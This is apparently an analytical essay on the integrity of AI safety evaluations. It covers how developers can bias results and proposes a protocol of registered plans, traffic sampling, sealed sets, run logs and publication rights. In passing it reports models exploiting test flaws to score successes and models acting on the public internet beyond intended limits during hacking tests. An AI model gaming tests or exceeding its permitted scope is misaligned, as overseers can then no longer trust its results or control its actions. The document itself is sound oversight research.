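Outside experts score their own list of cases, so the developer can't quietly remove any. But they see only that list and can't tell whether the developer ran another suite and hid the results. They know how many versions they received and how often they ran each one. If they keep access to one fixed version, as Charnock and colleagues recommend, they can also expose a lucky run by repeating it. Their cases prevent the developer from tuning the model to the test only if the cases are secret and new, and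 experts with only a few days mostly reuse old ones.

Red teams are good at finding failures, but they rate poorly in the table because the developer usually sets the topic, the hours and the definition of a successful attack, and can leave the one successful campaign out of its report. They do better against tuning, because a team that adapts to the model will look for whatever the training missed.

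A sealed test set stops the developer from picking its best run only if the holder limits the number of attempts. It stops the developer from tuning the model to the test only if the holder also hides the kind of scenario being tested, since Anthropic got its blackmail rate close to zero without copying any of the test cases.

Readers can compare a report with the registered plan to see whether the developer dropped a suite. This comparison won't show whether the developer picked a lucky run, because if the plan calls for one run of a suite, the developer can run it ten times and present the best as the only one.

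If the test cases are a random sample of user conversations, the developer could replay them on ten snapshots of the model and publish the lowest forecast failure rate. The real rate after release would then tend to be higher than the forecast, and readers could see that. Tuning the model to the test gains the developer little, because a model trained to behave well on everything users ask is a better model.

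The effect of weak elicitation can be large. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) improved results on one of UK AISI's hacking ranges by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. A report based on the smaller budget would have been accurate but misleading, though a reader who knew the budget could have allowed for it. In a random sample, the users supply the effort, so the developer can't understate the model's abilities by trying too little. But the sample measures what ordinary users get from the model, which may be far less than a determined attacker could get.

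The same playbook gives an example of how much the grading rule matters. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. When reviewers excluded successes that came from exploiting a flaw in the test, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

The failure rate also depends on whether the developer counts prompts or answers. Kaur points out that Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, counted harmful results for 4 of 328 prompts, although the model had answered each prompt five times. If one bad answer was enough to flag a prompt, the failure rate per answer could be from 0.24% to 1.2%. Outside experts and the holder of a sealed set apply their own rule, so a developer that uses a more lenient rule publicly contradicts them. In a random sample, the developer's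 grader produces both the forecast and the later check, so nobody would notice if the grader were lenient.

### One faulty model, tested every way

Suppose a model fails on 2% of requests about toxic chemicals, which make up 1 in 400 of all its requests, and never fails on anything else. It then fails on 1 in 20,000 requests overall, or 50 a day if users send a million requests a day.

| Test | Chance of a clean result | Failures found, on average |
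|---|---|---|
| General suite of 500 cases | 97.5% | 0.025 |
| Random sample of 10,000 turns | 61% | 0.5 |
| Random sample of 100,000 turns | 0.7% | 5 |
| Expert's 300 cases on toxic chemicals | 0.2% | 6 |

The general suite here has the same mix of topics as real traffic, so only one or two of its 500 cases are likely to involve toxic chemicals. Neither sealing nor registering the suite changes the 97.5%. A developer could follow its plan exactly, publish everything and still report no failures.

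Kaur calls it false certification when a model that sometimes fails passes a test with no failures. To get the risk of this below 5%, a tester would need about 150 cases on toxic chemicals or about 60,000 from general traffic. An expert who suspects the right field therefore needs about 1/400 as many cases as someone sampling general traffic.

The expert's six failures in 300 requests would give a failure rate of 2%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. An expert on a different subject would have found no failures. The 2% rate applies to real users only if their requests resemble the expert's. To work out the overall rate, the expert would also need to know that the field makes up 1 in 400 requests, and the developer has that figure.

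The sample of 100,000 turns doesn't depend on anyone suspecting a problem. It would contain about five failures, all involving toxic chemicals, and anyone who read them would see the pattern. The estimate of the overall failure rate would be rough, with an interval from about 1.6 to 12 per 100,000.

A red team told to look at toxic chemicals would probably find the failure. Even if it chose requests at random, it would have an even chance of finding the failure within 35 attempts, and a team that learns from each answer should need fewer. Finding it would prove that the model can fail in this way but wouldn't show how often. If the developer had told the team to look only at hacking, the team would report no failures.

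Suppose the developer already knows about the weakness. It could run the expert's suite ten times and publish the best result, which would lower the reported rate from 2% to about 0.9% on average. Or it could publish only the general suite's results. That takes no effort, almost always produces a clean report and leaves no trace unless a public plan had listed both suites.

### A combined protocol

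Kaur proposes four reforms: registered plans, reports that state what each result can statistically support, sealed test sets held by independent bodies, and independent evaluation. These would make most of the biases in the table harder to hide. They don't address the developer's choice among runs, or contracts that stop outsiders from publishing. A fuller protocol would have six parts.

The developer registers a plan before the final snapshot exists. In it, the developer lists every suite it will run on that snapshot, with the number of cases, grader, pass mark and elicitation budget for each, and specifies which results would raise the model's risk rating. This makes dropped cases, dropped suites, weak elicitation, changed graders and withheld results visible.

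For common failures, a public lottery draws conversations from a numbered list of recent traffic, and the developer publishes what it excluded from the list and why. This stops the developer from dropping cases that are on the list and from gaining by tuning its model to the test cases. It also gives readers a failure rate for ordinary use.

Outside experts and red teams look for harms that are too rare or too severe to leave to sampling, and they test the model with and without its safeguards. They help mainly against weak elicitation. They should choose their own cases and be free to change direction when they find something odd. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also calls for this, and warns that a narrow scope can let a company meet a commitment in form only.

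The holder of the experts' fixed cases keeps them secret but publishes what the suite is meant to measure, and releases the scoring rule with the results. This stops developers from tuning their models to the cases, as long as the holder saves half of them for the retest.

The developer also keeps a log of every run and every model version. Under the reporting framework of Reuel and colleagues, such a log records versions, tool use, failures and retries in enough detail for a third party to reconstruct the run, and gives a dated reason for each departure from the plan. An embedded evaluator reads the log and publishes how many runs and versions each suite had, so readers can see when a developer has picked its best run from many. The log also fixes the biggest weakness in registration, because the evaluator can use it to check whether anyone ran the suites before the developer registered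 them.

Last, outsiders need a right to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from contracts that required outside testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing their work. OpenAI said it reviewed their work for confidentiality and accuracy, and that payment never depended on the results. But the excerpts count the outputs of unreleased snapshots as confidential. A developer that tested 27 versions and released one could use that clause to keep outsiders from describing the other 26. OpenAI doesn't always block such results, since SecureBio published results for a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI had already replaced.

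A better contract would give the developer a fixed period, say two weeks, to correct errors and ask for the removal of trade secrets or dangerous details. The evaluator would decide the conclusions and could state what the developer had removed and whether any conclusion depended on it. METR's October terms with Anthropic come close to this, but Anthropic still removed most of the key evidence, so letting the evaluator disclose removals shows readers that evidence is missing but doesn't stop the developer from withholding it.

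### What the protocol would cost

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, which differ in how much the auditor must take on trust. At the first level, an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months testing one system and largely believes what the company says about it. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that this costs $300,000 to $600,000. At the second level, the auditor works for months, reads internal logs, interviews staff and repeats some of the company's own tests, which costs $1 million or more. The top two levels involve continuous monitoring and could cost several million dollars a year.

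The combined protocol needs roughly the second level, the lowest at which Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to catch cherry-picked results. For a developer with four major releases a year, one second-level audit at $1 million and four rounds of outside testing at first-level prices would cost between $2.2 million and $3.4 million. The total could be a good deal higher, because $1 million is the minimum for a second-level audit. By comparison, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to put an average of at least $200 million a year into their evaluation partnership.

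Computing adds less to the cost than one might expect. If each replayed reply costs ten cents, including grading, 100,000 of them cost $10,000. A hundred runs on UK AISI's hardest hacking range would cost about $17,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price. Long agent tasks with simulated tools would cost much more than chat replies, and a developer may need to run many thousands of these tasks.

Delay is a more serious drawback. Outsiders should have at least 20 working days with a version close to the final one; SecureBio had about 16. If all the tests ran in parallel, the developer would have to finish its model perhaps a week earlier than it did for SecureBio. A serious finding would add more time, because the developer would have to fix the model and the outsiders would have to retest it.

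The developer would also have to give outsiders versions of the model without safeguards, the run logs, time with its staff and a partial view of the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may lack staff experienced in setting up such access safely. They suggest a dedicated liaison and standard terms, so the two sides don't negotiate from scratch each time.

Qualified evaluators are probably the scarcest resource. METR's team spent eleven weeks on one question about one company. Applying a protocol to every major release at six companies would take many times that. A hurried or inexperienced auditor could also make a weak report look trustworthy.

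### What a determined developer could still do

A second-level audit assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. Brundage and colleagues say it can't detect sophisticated fraud or undisclosed training runs. A developer could secretly run its suites on computers that the log doesn't cover, keep the best-scoring snapshot, and then register a plan and follow it perfectly.

To catch a hidden run, auditors would have to account for all of the company's computing power, so that the run showed up as missing hours. The strictest audits that Brundage and colleagues describe would add tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. In January 2026 they judged that such audits were infeasible but might become possible in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

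A developer has easier options that involve no fraud. It can offer its best-behaved product for testing while a riskier one runs inside the company or at a single large customer. Brundage and colleagues call the resulting mistake "portfolio blindness". It can also change the system prompt, the tools or a filter a week after the tests, so that the results no longer apply to the product in use. Auditors can check whether the released model's answers have the same statistical pattern as the tested model's, but they would have to repeat the comparison after every update.

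The developer still has a say in what goes on the list of traffic and which evidence counts as a trade secret. It may also choose its evaluators, unless someone else assigns them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. That would discourage such refusals, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again may hesitate to draw that conclusion.

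A developer can also decline the whole arrangement. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House accord keeps the United States relying on self-regulation. The companies now hiring auditors under the accord could write most of this protocol into their contracts, but none of the accord's published deadlines requires them to.

### What to leave to developers

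AI companies see outside testing mainly as a supplement to their own. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* recommends third-party assessments "where appropriate", to confirm a company's claims, add independent methods or fill gaps in expertise. The companies have four good arguments for choosing many of the test cases themselves.

Speed is one reason to let developers choose their own test cases. A developer may test hundreds of snapshots during training, and staff can find a bug in the morning and fix it by the evening. Registering each test or waiting for an outsider would delay these fixes and make the model less safe. This reason is decisive for tests that guide development, but much weaker for the final report, because a month's delay is short compared with the time that people will spend using the model.

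Secrecy is a good reason to limit who sees weapons-related questions, a model without safeguards or the details of a working attack. Outside tests can also go wrong. OpenAI (2026) reported that in hacking tests run by two outside evaluators, its models acted on the public internet beyond the intended limits, so a developer may reasonably insist on where a dangerous test runs and how the evaluator isolates it. But secrecy doesn't justify letting the developer choose the cases or decide whether to disclose the result, because a cleared outsider can work on the developer's premises.

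The argument from expertise is strongest for tests that involve retraining the model. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations outside the large labs could do this, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods. It changed the training process in response to their review and published its reasons for rejecting some of their suggestions. For such experiments, the developer should choose and run the cases, and outsiders should see enough detail to criticise them.

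Developers also tend to know best how to get good performance out of their models. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the surrounding software condensed earlier steps while keeping the important details. An outsider who didn't know this would have underestimated the model. But a developer can share such knowledge without choosing the test cases, and OpenAI says it now gives evaluators guidance on how to get the best performance from its models.

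The last argument is that a developer's staff see strange behaviour first and should be able to follow it up without a registered plan. But the developer needs fresh test cases before it can say how often the behaviour happens or that a fix has worked.

Developers can reasonably choose the test cases for debugging, early exploration and experiments that only they can run. The argument for letting them choose is weak when the result is a published failure rate, a comparison with a competitor or a claim that a severe danger is absent. It is weakest when a pass allows the release to go ahead, because the developer then gains most from choosing favorable cases.
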